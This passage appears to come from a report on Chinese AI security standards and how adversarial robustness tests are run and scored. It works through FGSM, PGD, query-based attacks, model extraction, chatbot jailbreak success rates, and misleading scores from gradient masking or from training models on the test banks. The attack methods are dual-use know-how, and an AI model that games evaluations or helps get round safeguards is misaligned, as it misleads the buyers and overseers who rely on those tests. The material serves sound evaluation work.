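| Generated content | Share of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks | At least 90 per cent |
| Backdoors | Inspect the model regularly and deal with any found | None in the clause |
| Injection and adversarial attacks | Monitor inputs continuously to prevent them | None in the clause |

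The 31 risks range from incitement to subvert state power to the violation of business ethics. To test for them, the annex recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated every month. The bank should include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern socialist core values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. A further 500 questions cover what the model should refuse to answer, and another 500 cover what it should not refuse, which makes it harder for a model to pass by refusing everything.

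Even the content figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If an assessor asked 2,000 questions, 50 of them about one risk, a model that failed all 50 and passed the rest would score 97.5 per cent. The standard also gives, as an example of an optional measure, using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. The passages on the training and assessment banks do not require them to contain different questions, and a model trained on the test questions will do better on them than on new ones.

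The 90 per cent figure also does not measure adversarial robustness, because somebody who wants a prohibited answer can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

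Monitoring inputs is a legitimate defence, but it is part of the service, not the model. Suppose one service has a filter that catches 95 of 100 attacks, and its model fails on all 5 that get through. Another has a filter that catches 80, and its model fails on half of the remaining 20. The first service has 5 failures and the second has 10, although the second has the more robust model. If attackers learn to evade both filters, the first service will fail on all 100 attacks and the second on about 50. An assessor should therefore test the model with and without the filter.

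In its note on *Cybersecurity Technology*, the SAMR draft that preceded GB/T 45654, CSET judged that the text addressed some cybersecurity concerns but mainly targeted content the Communist Party objects to. For the final version, CSET's translators mostly translated *anquan* as "safety", although the official English title uses "security". They chose "safety" because they thought the standard dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and this choice is consistent with the figures above.

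The only normative reference in GB/T 45654-2025 is an information security vocabulary, so a chatbot provider can meet that standard without applying GB/T 42888-2023. A customer who wants evidence about attacks as well as content should ask for assessment against both standards and specify the attack tests separately.

### The draft guide of January 2026

TC260 gave robustness a more definite place in *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a consultation draft with general security guidance for organisations in every sector that use AI. Like GB/T 42888, it is meant to be useful to regulators, and it also mentions third-party testing bodies. It is a practice guide, which ranks below a national standard. Hao Chunliang is listed as a drafter of this guide, GB/T 45654 and both versions of GB/T 42888.

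The guide covers an AI application from planning to retirement. At the design stage, it calls for organisations to build in robustness, along with explainability, fairness, reliability, transparency, privacy and alignment with values. At the next stage, verification, it calls for checks on measures of reliability, fairness, transparency and explainability, but doesn't mention robustness. This second list is open-ended, so an organisation may still include robustness, but one that checks only the listed properties could design for robustness without measuring it.

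It then describes security tests for three kinds of application:

- For systems that generate content, the organisation tests the safeguards against illegal, misleading or inaccurate output, and against interference with the output.
- For systems that control physical devices, it checks that the device avoids unplanned collisions and does not shake violently or keep stalling.
- For systems involved in major decisions, it tests explainability, transparency and the robustness of decisions when the input suffers interference, and looks for backdoors.

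The traffic-sign model fits awkwardly into this scheme. A car is a physical device, so the guide specifies a collision test. That test will reveal a misread stop sign only if the route includes a disturbed sign and an object the car could hit. The guide reserves its explicit robustness test for major decisions, a term it doesn't define. Approving a mortgage presumably counts, but it is less clear whether braking at a junction does, even though an error there could kill someone.

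The guide also sets no attack, budget or pass mark for the robustness test. An organisation compares the results with the security level it planned. If the shortfall is small, it adjusts the model and tests again, and if the shortfall is large, it returns to design. This is a reasonable way to manage a project, but an organisation that plans for a lower level will pass more easily. A third-party laboratory should therefore report the planned level next to the result.

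Unlike GB/T 42888, the guide adopts the national AI vocabulary, which includes a definition of robustness. Its definition of an adversarial example, taken from an ISO/IEC technical report, requires the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. This confidence requirement can change a score. Suppose an attack makes the model misread 60 of 100 road signs, but the model's confidence exceeds 90 per cent on only 25 of them. A laboratory that counts every error reports an attack success rate of 60 per cent, while one that applies the definition strictly, with 90 per cent as its cut-off, reports 25 per cent.

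The guide asks organisations to repeat the security tests every year and whenever monitoring reveals a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a marked change in the application's use or scale, the organisation must check whether the original safeguards still work and return to planning if they do not. If the developer updates a model every month, an annual test would leave up to eleven versions unexamined, unless the contract requires testing after updates.

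Each application is graded at one of five risk levels, which determines how much care it needs. Every organisation that builds or runs the application should have a security capability at least equal to that grade. For the grading method, the guide cites another national standard without giving its number. TC260 released what appears to be the draft of that standard on 15 July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026). The article gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, which may be a misprint for 2026. The 2026 date would make the consultation 60 days long, about the same as the one for GB/T 42888.

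## Running the attack tests and computing the scores

To test a requirement such as "at least 70 per cent accuracy under attack", a laboratory chooses a set of photographs, attacks each one and counts the model's mistakes. The national standard for evaluating deep neural networks is GB/T 45225-2025 (SAMR, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), which was published and took effect on 24 January 2025. TC28, the general information technology committee, was responsible for it rather than TC260, and CESI is listed first among the drafting bodies.

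Clause 4 of GB/T 45225 sets out the indicators in about five pages, clause 5 covers assessment levels, and clause 6 describes the process in about nine pages. The guidance on choosing indicators and thresholds is in an informative annex, so an evaluator can depart from its thresholds and still follow the standard. The free part of the English translation ends in the definitions, before the first indicator, but two robustness indicators are public because a group standard restates them. *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), from 四川省网络空间安全协会, a cybersecurity association in Sichuan province, attributes the degree of model extraction to clause 4.8 b) of GB/T 45225 and the average number of queries to clause 4.8 c).

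GB/T 45225 defines an adversarial example as an input with slight interference that is highly likely to make an algorithm give a wrong output, or even a particular output. Unlike TC260's draft guide of January 2026, it does not require high confidence in the wrong output, so an evaluator would count every wrong answer. The Sichuan association adds a note that excludes plainly visible tampering, so its version would probably not cover a printed patch on a stop sign.

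### The 2018 specification

GB/T 45225 resembles earlier work, but whether it derives from that work is unconfirmed. The group standard T/CESA 1026-2018 already covered the evaluation of deep learning algorithms. A China Electrotechnical Society draft on visual inspection of power equipment cites another specification from that year, AIOSS-01-2018, whose Chinese title is the same as that of GB/T 45225 except for the added word 规范 ("specification"). A connection is therefore plausible, but the foreword of GB/T 45225 lists no predecessor, and a similar title does not show that the drafters kept the indicators or formulas. A buyer should not treat a test report under AIOSS-01-2018 as equivalent to one under the national standard.

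GB/T 45225 may also be linked to academic work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) proposed 23 metrics and tested them on three image collections. Some metrics assess the test examples, for instance by how noticeable the alterations are, while others assess the model's structure and behaviour. Three names on the paper, Bao Wei, Liu Xianglong and Liu Aishan, also appear among the standard's drafters. They are probably the same people, since the paper came from Beihang University, one of the drafting bodies. This overlap does not establish that the standard adopted any of the 23 metrics.

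### The fast gradient sign method

The Sichuan association divides a white-box test into eight steps. The tester loads the test data, loads the model, selects the loss function that the developer used in training, and calculates the gradient for each sample. The loss function is the formula for the model's error, L, and the gradient consists of the slopes gᵢ from the stop-sign example. The tester then uses the gradient to alter each sample, runs the model on the altered samples, collects its answers and calculates the indicators.

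The simplest way to use those slopes is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. As 易, 王 and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks in Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the approach, the attacker finds the model's fast gradient direction and adds a perturbation along it. If x is the photograph, y its correct label and ε the perturbation budget, the altered photograph is

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g)), where g is the gradient of L(x, y) with respect to x.

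The sign function replaces every positive slope with +1 and every negative slope with −1, and leaves zero unchanged. The clip function sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit.

For example, three of the photograph's 150,528 values might be 120, 40 and 252, with slopes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.002. With a budget of 8, FGSM changes them to 128, 32 and 260. The last value is invalid, so the tester sets it to 255. The expected rise in the model's error from these three changes is 8 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.002, or 0.326. Such small rises, added up over the whole photograph, may change the model's answer.

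Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the error. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the photograph to increase the error. A tester with the model files therefore needs little extra software. FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation for each photograph.

The slope, however, describes the error only near the original photograph. Suppose the error rises as one value goes from 120 to 123, then falls until it is lower at 128 than it was at 120. Because the slope at 120 is positive, FGSM jumps to 128, which lowers the model's error. A tester who moved in smaller steps and recalculated the slope each time would stop near 123.

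### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller change. Despite the name, the attacker climbs towards a higher error. A typical run has the following steps:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current version of the photograph.
3. Change each value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error.
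4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes a mistake or the run reaches its maximum number of steps.

In symbols, if x₀ is the starting point and xₜ the photograph after t steps,

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at xₜ and P is the correction in step 4, known as projection. With a budget of 8, a value that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If it has reached 127 and the next step adds 2, projection brings it back from 129 to 128. It can still move down again later if the slope changes sign.

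A tester can repeat the run from several random starting points and count the model as fooled if any run succeeds. Five runs of 20 steps take up to 100 gradient calculations per photograph, or 100,000 for a test set of 1,000, while FGSM needs only 1,000 for the same set. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes attack-based evaluation as highly time-consuming, but notes that the alternative, certifying robustness mathematically, is usually hard to apply to large and complex models.

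In one variant of the repeated attack, the tester combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps, so that one erratic gradient does not send the search in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Tsinghua University, covers this momentum method among other topics. The method is useful for attacks through a substitute model, because an alteration fitted too closely to the substitute may not work on the real model.

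The Sichuan association's eight steps fit both FGSM and PGD, but the association does not specify a perturbation budget or a number of attack steps, so a laboratory could follow the procedure exactly and still have a wide choice of attack strength. The test report should state the algorithm, ε, α, the number of steps, the number of random starts and the range of the pixel values. Readers need the pixel range to interpret ε, because a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1.

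The report should also state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御* (2018), an overview hosted by Zhejiang University, uses this distinction to classify attack algorithms. To make the model answer "speed limit", the tester would lower the error for that label instead of raising the error for "stop". A 10 per cent success rate may be more worrying in a targeted test than in an untargeted one, because a targeted attack is harder.

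### A query attack

If the developer refuses to hand over the model files, the tester can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns. 石, 卢 and colleagues (2025), in *基于数值微分的对抗样本生成算法*, did this with central differences on images of handwritten digits. This is the method of raising and lowering each value from the stop-sign example. If h is the size of each change, the estimated slope is

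gᵢ ≈ (L with value i raised by h − L with value i lowered by h) ÷ 2h.

Their attack begins with random noise and improves the alteration over repeated steps. A fitness function rewards the attack's effect and penalizes the size of the alteration. Comparing the results with those of a test that sets a fixed limit on alteration size requires knowing how large the successful alterations were.

The method is practical for small images. A digit in a single-colour picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so a full estimate takes 1,568 queries and 20 steps take 31,360. On a traffic-sign photograph, 20 steps would take about six million queries. The tester can use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction, measuring the change in the error, and averaging the results over many directions. With 50 directions and a forward and backward measurement for each, 20 steps take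 2,000 queries. This estimate is less accurate, but it only needs to be accurate enough to find a mistake.

If the interface returns only a label, the tester has no error value to measure and must use either the search from an already misread picture or the substitute model described earlier. The tester therefore starts the Sichuan association's six-step black-box procedure by analyzing what the interface accepts and returns. The tester then builds a test set, creates the altered inputs, submits them, collects the answers and calculates the indicators.

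A laboratory that runs both white-box and black-box tests may use different test data for each, which makes the scores hard to compare. For a white-box test, the Sichuan association accepts either the original test data or a set the tester builds, but for a black-box test it mentions only a set the tester builds. A model might score 69 per cent in the white-box test and 80 per cent in the black-box test partly because the black-box photographs were easier. Using the same photographs in both would let the laboratory attribute the difference to the attacks.

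### The indicators and their formulas

The table lists the indicators an evaluator is most likely to encounter. Its definition of attack success rate follows the Sichuan association's wording. The association gives no formula for accuracy under attack, but the usual one is simple enough to write into a contract.

| Indicator | Formula | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attack samples ÷ all attack samples | The attack works often |
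| Accuracy under attack | Correct answers on attacked inputs ÷ all test inputs | The model often remains correct |
| Degree of model extraction | Inputs on which the substitute and original agree ÷ all inputs in the data set | An attacker can copy the model closely |
| Average number of queries | Queries in successful attacks ÷ number of successful attacks | An attack needs many attempts |

Researchers also use indicators outside this table. In *基于决策边界光滑度的深度学习模型对抗鲁棒性评估指标*, 吴, 汪 and colleagues (2025) compare their own metric with six others, including minimal perturbation and the model's average confidence in the true label. To measure minimal perturbation, the tester looks for the smallest ε at which each photograph fools the model, rather than fixing ε at 8 and counting failures. 吴, 汪 and colleagues object that attack-based evaluation depends on the chosen attack and perturbation size, which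 is a good reason to report both with every score.

### One thousand photographs

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 traffic-sign photographs, and the model classifies 920 of them correctly before any attack. The laboratory then attacks those 920. The model misclassifies 230 of them and still classifies 690 correctly.

- The attack success rate is 230 ÷ 920, or 25 per cent.
- Accuracy under attack is 690 ÷ 1,000, or 69 per cent.
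- Total error is (80 + 230) ÷ 1,000, or 31 per cent.

All three figures are correct, but they have different denominators or count different mistakes. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the model "resisted 75 per cent of attacks". A buyer who required 70 per cent accuracy under attack might then think the model had passed, although its accuracy was 69 per cent.

The wording "all attack samples" leaves the attack success rate partly ambiguous. If the laboratory also attacks the 80 photographs that the model already misread, the denominator becomes 1,000. The rate is then 23 per cent if the laboratory counts only newly wrong answers, or 31 per cent if it counts every wrong answer after the attack and the 80 remain wrong. The contract should therefore require the laboratory to attack only correctly classified inputs, or at least to publish the counts.

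The figures fit together through a short formula:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

With an original accuracy of 92 per cent and an attack success rate of 25 per cent, the model's accuracy under attack is 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 per cent. This formula holds when the success rate covers only inputs the model originally classified correctly and every attack sample comes from one of them. Neither factor is enough alone. A second model with an original accuracy of 70 per cent and an attack success rate of 10 per cent has a lower accuracy under attack, at 63 per cent, even though fewer of the attacks on it succeed.

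Accuracy under attack is more useful to a driver, who is affected by the model's mistakes whatever their cause. The attack success rate is more useful to an engineer checking whether a defence works, because it excludes photographs that the model misread before the attack. A good report gives both, and readers can calculate whichever rate they need from the four counts of 1,000, 920, 230 and 690.

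### Copying the model and counting queries

The degree of model extraction concerns theft rather than wrong answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) explain in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that an attacker can query a secret model to label data and then train a substitute on those labels. For the traffic-sign model, the tester would submit photographs, record the answers, train a new classifier on them and compare the two models on photographs not used to train the new one.

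The definition and formula in the Sichuan standard conflict. The association describes the indicator as the difference in performance between the substitute and the original, and attributes this definition to GB/T 45225. The accompanying formula instead counts how often their predictions match:

degree of extraction = (sum of m(x) over the data set) ÷ number of inputs,

where m(x) is 1 if the two models give the same answer and 0 if they do not.

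Suppose both models classify 920 of 1,000 photographs correctly but make their 80 mistakes on different photographs. The difference in accuracy is zero, but the formula gives 84 per cent because the models agree only on the 840 photographs that both get right. A low figure means that the copying succeeded under the written definition but failed under the formula. An evaluator needs the Chinese text of clause 4.8 b) to tell whether the conflict began in GB/T 45225 or in the Sichuan standard. A report should specify which calculation the laboratory used.

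The tester also needs to report how many queries were used to train the substitute. An 84 per cent match after 1,000 queries is a worse result for the developer than the same match after a million. Two models trained independently for the same task will also agree on many answers, so it helps to train a comparison model without using the original's answers. If that model also matches the original on 84 per cent of photographs, the queries have added little by this measure.

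The average number of queries measures the effort behind an attack and, by definition, covers only successful attacks. If three attacks succeed after 200, 400 and 900 queries, the average is 500, even if the tester gave up on seven other photographs after 10,000 queries each. Averaging over all ten attempts would give 7,150. The report should give the query limit and the success rate next to the average, and count the queries used to estimate gradients as well as those that tested a finished picture.

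### Large models in GB/T 45288.2

The corresponding national standard for large models is GB/T 45288.2-2025, SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025). It took effect on the day it was issued, 28 February 2025, and TC28 and CESI had the same roles as for GB/T 45225. The standard covers abilities ranging from text classification and mathematical reasoning to generating video with sound, but it contains no attack test or robustness indicator.

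An informative annex gives formulas for tasks with reference answers, and an evaluator can use them for robustness by calculating each score before and after an alteration. For classification, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total. For information extraction, the standard also uses recall, the share of relevant items that the model finds, and precision, the share of its reported items that are correct. It combines them as

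F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A model that extracts names from news reports might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, for an F1 of about 0.85. If someone replaces characters in the reports and recall falls to 0.6 while precision stays the same, F1 falls to 0.72. The annex also includes BLEU for translation and Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The drop in either score could show how much an altered input damages the output, although a correct answer in different words would also lose points.

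Two of the standard's human-rated criteria are more closely related to robustness. Consistency measures whether the model gives logically compatible answers when someone asks the same question at another time or in different words. Harmfulness includes whether the model refuses harmful requests. Raters score each criterion from 1 to 5, and the laboratory averages the scores. A harmfulness score of 5 means that the model strictly refuses all potentially harmful questions and gives no indirect help.

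These ratings are awkward for counting successful attacks because the scale describes how a model behaves "in most cases" or "in a few cases", which a rater cannot easily apply to one answer. An attack test needs a separate yes-or-no rule, such as "the answer contains at least one usable instruction for the prohibited act". The laboratory can then report the number of successful attacks alongside the average rating.

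### Altering text

In a text attack, the tester has to replace a character or word with another that exists, because a word can't be shifted by 8 steps the way a pixel's brightness can. A gradient may still show which words matter. The budget might allow changes to at most 5 characters in a text of 50, provided readers still understand the same meaning.

*中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* (张, 2025) tested ChatGPT with nine Chinese black-box attack methods based on word importance. In a typical attack of this kind, the tester removes one word at a time to see how much the model's output changes, then alters the most influential words first. In a restaurant review, the tester might replace 垃圾 ("rubbish") with the similar-sounding 辣鸡 (literally "spicy chicken"), which is internet slang for the same insult. A sentiment classifier should still label the review as negative, so the attack succeeds if the label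 changes to positive. The formulas used to score attacks on photographs also apply to these text attacks.

The team calculated an attack success rate and proposed a robustness score for each attack method. A model can therefore have nine scores, and an average would not show which method worked best.

### When a rater has to decide

A conversation may have no correct label. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 prompts, each written to obtain prohibited instructions. The model refuses 900, gives irrelevant or harmless answers to 60, and supplies the instructions in response to 40. The refusal rate is 90 per cent, but the attack success rate is 4 per cent, not 10. The Sichuan association defines the refusal rate as refusals divided by total inputs, so this rate does not distinguish the 60 harmless answers from the 40 harmful ones.

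The association also requires laboratories to exclude timeouts caused by network or system faults from the refusal rate. If 50 of 1,000 calls time out and the model refuses 855 of the rest, its refusal rate is 855 ÷ 950, or 90 per cent. Keeping the timeouts in the denominator would give 85.5 per cent. If an input exceeds the model's maximum length, the laboratory cuts it to that length. If the cut changes the result, the laboratory does not count the attack as successful. The rule does not remove that input from the denominator, so such cases lower the attack success rate.

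GB/T 45288.2 permits automated scoring, human raters and another large model as judge. For human raters, it requires clear rules, training and an analysis of how consistent their scores are. For a model judge, it requires human review during the test and suggests cross-checking with several models. An attack test needs the same precautions. If a judge detects 95 per cent of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, it flags 38 of the 40 harmful answers in the example and 48 of the other 960. The reported attack success rate would be 8.6 per cent instead of 4. Human raters can estimate both error rates by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers.

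The standard also requires at least 200 test items for each ability and averages the results of three runs. The average measures typical performance, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 prompts in each run, and the 20 prompts are different each time. The average attack success rate is 10 per cent, but 60 prompts, or 30 per cent, have worked at least once. The laboratory should report both figures and state how many attempts it allowed.

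*Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), from the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), provides a framework and metrics for testing how well language models resist adversarial attacks. It is not a Chinese national standard, so a buyer who wants a model tested for both general abilities and resistance to attack would have to name it, or another attack procedure, alongside GB/T 45288.2.

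## How a robustness score can mislead

In the traffic-sign example, one attack with one budget fooled the model on 230 of the 920 photographs it had read correctly, which left 69 per cent accuracy under attack. A better attack with the same budget might have fooled it on 500. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. A laboratory can calculate the figure correctly and still give the buyer a wrong idea of the model, though the details it publishes often show why the figure is misleading.

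### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

If the calculated slope is zero for every pixel, FGSM and PGD leave the photograph unchanged, and the laboratory counts the attack as resisted. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the model still has the weakness but the attacker cannot use the gradient to find it.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in models with no defence, which they had trained to classify bubbles on ballot papers as marked or blank. For one image, a network gave "marked" a raw score of about 49 and "blank" about −49. The software converts raw scores to probabilities using exponentials, and in 32-bit arithmetic these came out as exactly 1 and 0. The gradient depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, so it was exactly zero.

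One network, ResNet-20, had an accuracy of 17 per cent under the standard attack with a budget of 4 steps out of 255, 30 per cent with a budget of 8, and 65 per cent with a budget of 16. These figures cannot all reflect the best attack, because an attacker with a budget of 16 may also use any alteration allowed under a budget of 4. When the team replaced the usual loss function with the difference between the two raw scores, accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 4. A second ResNet-20, trained on easier pictures, kept 100 per cent accuracy under the standard attack even at a budget of 255, which lets the attacker turn the picture into any other picture. Its accuracy also fell to zero with the new loss function.

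A buyer should therefore distrust a score that rises with the budget or stays high when the budget is unlimited. This caution applies to the Sichuan association's white-box procedure, in which the tester uses the developer's own training loss. For most classifiers that is cross-entropy, the loss that produced the false scores on the ballots. A laboratory could follow all eight steps and still report that a model is robust when it is not.

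Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box tester knows more about the model. This happened in Song and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The black-box Square Attack succeeded more often than the white-box PGD on all six models, with rates of 83 and 76 per cent on one of them. The PGD settings may explain this. The stated budget was 0.1, but PGD took only 10 steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value at most 0.025 from where it started, a quarter of the budget. Readers can check for this problem by multiplying the step size by the number of steps.

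Researchers have known about false robustness for years. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts how researchers found that FGSM underestimates a model's weakness, and how Athalye and colleagues then showed that some defences only concealed the gradient. In 2020, Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Many models that had looked robust did much worse against it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field.

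Newer defences have brought the problem back in other forms. Some use a generative model to clean each picture before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, reports that attack software has calculated the gradient through that cleaning stage incorrectly. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and rebuild the picture. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used a substitute gradient. Another, which rebuilt pictures more realistically, lost only a little accuracy under the same adapted attacks. Hard-to-attack gradients are therefore a reason to test a defence further, but they don't prove that it is ineffective.

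A fixed set of attacks is a good minimum, but the tester should also find out how the defence works and adapt the attacks to get around it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists the lack of such adapted attacks among the common pitfalls of evaluation, along with too few iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss function. If a laboratory reports only "PGD, 10 steps" for a model with a defence, a buyer should ask which other attacks it tried.

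### One model at several budgets

A robustness score means almost nothing without the attack's perturbation budget. The table gives the accuracy of three of Mahmood's ballot classifiers under the corrected attack, using only images that each classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a deep network | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% |
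| SimpleCNN, a small network | 100% | 82.4% | 50% | 0% |
| Linear classifier | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49.9% |

Depending on the attack budget, a supplier could truthfully say that VGG-16 withstood every attack or that it failed on nearly all of them. VGG-16 even goes from far ahead of the linear classifier at a budget of 8 to far behind it at 32. The usual remedy is to publish a curve of accuracy against budget, as Dong did in a benchmark of attacks and defences. If a contract needs a single number, the buyer should base the budget on what an attacker could plausibly do. Mahmood and colleagues judged changes of up to 8 unnoticeable on a screen and up to 16 unnoticeable on paper.

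The 50 per cent figures also don't show how accuracy differed between classes. Half of the test pictures were blank bubbles and half were marked ones. At a budget of 16, the attack made SimpleCNN classify every blank bubble as marked, while the model still classified every marked bubble correctly. Similarly, a traffic-sign model with 69 per cent accuracy under attack might fail on every stop sign. The laboratory should publish results for each class, or at least for the classes where a mistake is dangerous.

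### From test pictures to real ones

In the ballot study, the score also depended heavily on the test set. A ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles scored 99.98 per cent on bubbles of that kind, but 78.6 per cent when the test set also included borderline marks. The borderline marks were artificial, so the lower figure does not predict accuracy in a real election. The drop does show that a high score on clear marks is little evidence of accuracy on untidy ballots.

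A buyer who looked only at the attack score would have chosen the network that was worse at reading difficult ballots. At a budget of 16, the network trained on easy pictures kept 99.5 per cent accuracy under the corrected attack, while the accuracy of the one trained with borderline marks fell to zero. Buyers should look for a description of where and how the test pictures were collected. If there is none, the laboratory can repeat the test on a random sample of pictures from the place of use and report ordinary accuracy next to accuracy under attack.

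The images in a digital test may also differ greatly from what a camera or scanner captures. Mahmood and colleagues printed their altered bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. The printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which destroys much of a finely tuned alteration. In the digital test with a budget of 16, SimpleCNN misread every blank bubble. After printing, it read all of them correctly, even at a budget of 64. The linear classifier misread every blank bubble at a budget of 16 in both tests.

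SimpleCNN may still be vulnerable to printed attacks, because the attack in this test took no account of the printer or of a noise-removing network that the team had placed in front of the classifiers. An attacker who knew about both could optimise the alteration to survive them, for example by averaging the gradient over many simulated printouts. A physical test of the traffic-sign model would put printed signs and stickers in front of the car's own camera. If a test report lists no printer, camera or viewing distance, the test was almost certainly digital.

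### Query limits and sample sizes

The average number of queries depends on the query limit the laboratory sets. Suppose it runs 100 black-box attacks with a limit of 100 queries each. Fifty succeed, after 40 queries on average, and the other 50 reach the limit. The average is 40 if the laboratory counts only the successes, or 70 if it counts each failure as 100 queries. The 70 is a minimum, because the failed attacks would have needed an unknown number of further queries to succeed.

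Raising the limit can make a model look better while the attack does more damage. If the laboratory allows 1,000 queries and another 30 attacks succeed after 500 queries on average, the average over successes becomes

(50 × 40 + 30 × 500) ÷ 80 = 212.5.

By this measure the model now looks five times as hard to attack, although the attack success rate has risen from 50 to 80 per cent. A better report would give the share of attacks that succeed at several limits, here 50 per cent within 100 queries and 80 per cent within 1,000. Limits vary widely in research too. Song and colleagues stopped Square Attack after 200 iterations on CIFAR-10 but allowed 5,000 on handwritten digits.

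Small samples cause a different problem. Suppose a laboratory attacks 59 randomly chosen photographs and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

and it would be smaller still for any higher rate. The laboratory can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 photographs the chance is just over 0.05, so the claim fails. A claim of less than 1 per cent needs 299 photographs without a success. If one attack does succeed, the laboratory needs 93 photographs instead of 59 to claim less than 5 per cent.

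This calculation requires independent samples, and 59 consecutive frames from one video of one stop sign are closer to a single sample. It also applies only to the attack the laboratory used, with the same settings. A larger sample gives a more precise success rate for a weak attack, but it does not show the buyer how often a strong attack would succeed.

Even a success rate below 5 per cent may be too high, because an attacker can choose which photographs to use. Blank bubbles on ballots are meant to be identical, so a dishonest printer who finds one alteration that works can print it on every ballot. Mahmood and colleagues also considered a race with a 2-point margin in which 12 per cent of voters left the contest blank. An attack on every ballot that succeeded 10 per cent of the time gave the losing candidate a lead of about half a point, assuming that 30 per cent of voters whose ballots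 came back as double-marked submitted them anyway.

### Models tuned to the test

A model trained on the attack and photographs used in the test gets a score that overstates its robustness, as with the question banks for chatbots. A model trained to resist one kind of change may have little protection against another. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that ran 9 types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 models. When the benchmark's designers scored each model by its worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved.

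*Auto-ART* also reports that certain settings of TRADES, a popular method for training robust models, lead to gradient masking and inflated scores. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best PGD score could easily select a masked model without intending to cheat.

A model can also pass by luck. A model with a true attack success rate of 5 per cent has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing the 59-photograph test without a failure. If a developer submits 20 such versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent.

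Signs of a misleading score include a test that uses only public photographs, a test that uses a single well-known attack, and a report that doesn't mention earlier versions of the model. A laboratory can keep some photographs secret, add an unannounced attack, and state how many versions it tested. Secrecy makes the result harder for others to check, so the laboratory could publish the old photographs whenever it replaces them.

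### RDI and DBSE

Because attack scores depend so heavily on the attack, two Chinese university teams proposed measures in 2025 that use none. Song and colleagues, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, presented the Robustness Difference Index (RDI) at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The tester runs ordinary pictures through the model and records its features, the numbers it calculates just before its answer. The pictures that the model puts in one class form a cluster. RDI compares how tight the clusters are with how far apart they lie:

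RDI = (D − d) ÷ the larger of D and d,

where d is the average distance of pictures from the centre of their own cluster, and D is the average distance of the cluster centres from their common centre. If D is 10 and d is 4, RDI is 0.6. Song and colleagues reason that tight, widely separated clusters leave each picture far from the boundary between classes, so an attacker has to change it more.

The RDI paper compared RDI with average accuracy under four attacks, using five image datasets and 31 combinations of model and dataset. Within each dataset, RDI ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did. It also ranked five speech recognition models in the same order as their accuracy under an audio attack. RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 for PGD.

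The second measure is Decision Boundary Shannon Entropy (DBSE), from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation Metrics for Adversarial Robustness Based on the Smoothness of Decision Boundary*, the paper by 吴 and 汪 cited in the previous section. They assume that a smooth boundary between classes makes a model harder to attack. To find the boundary, the tester blends two pictures from different classes half and half. If the model's confidence in the two classes differs by no more than 0.01, the tester keeps the blend. Otherwise, the blend replaces whichever picture shares its class, and the tester blends again.

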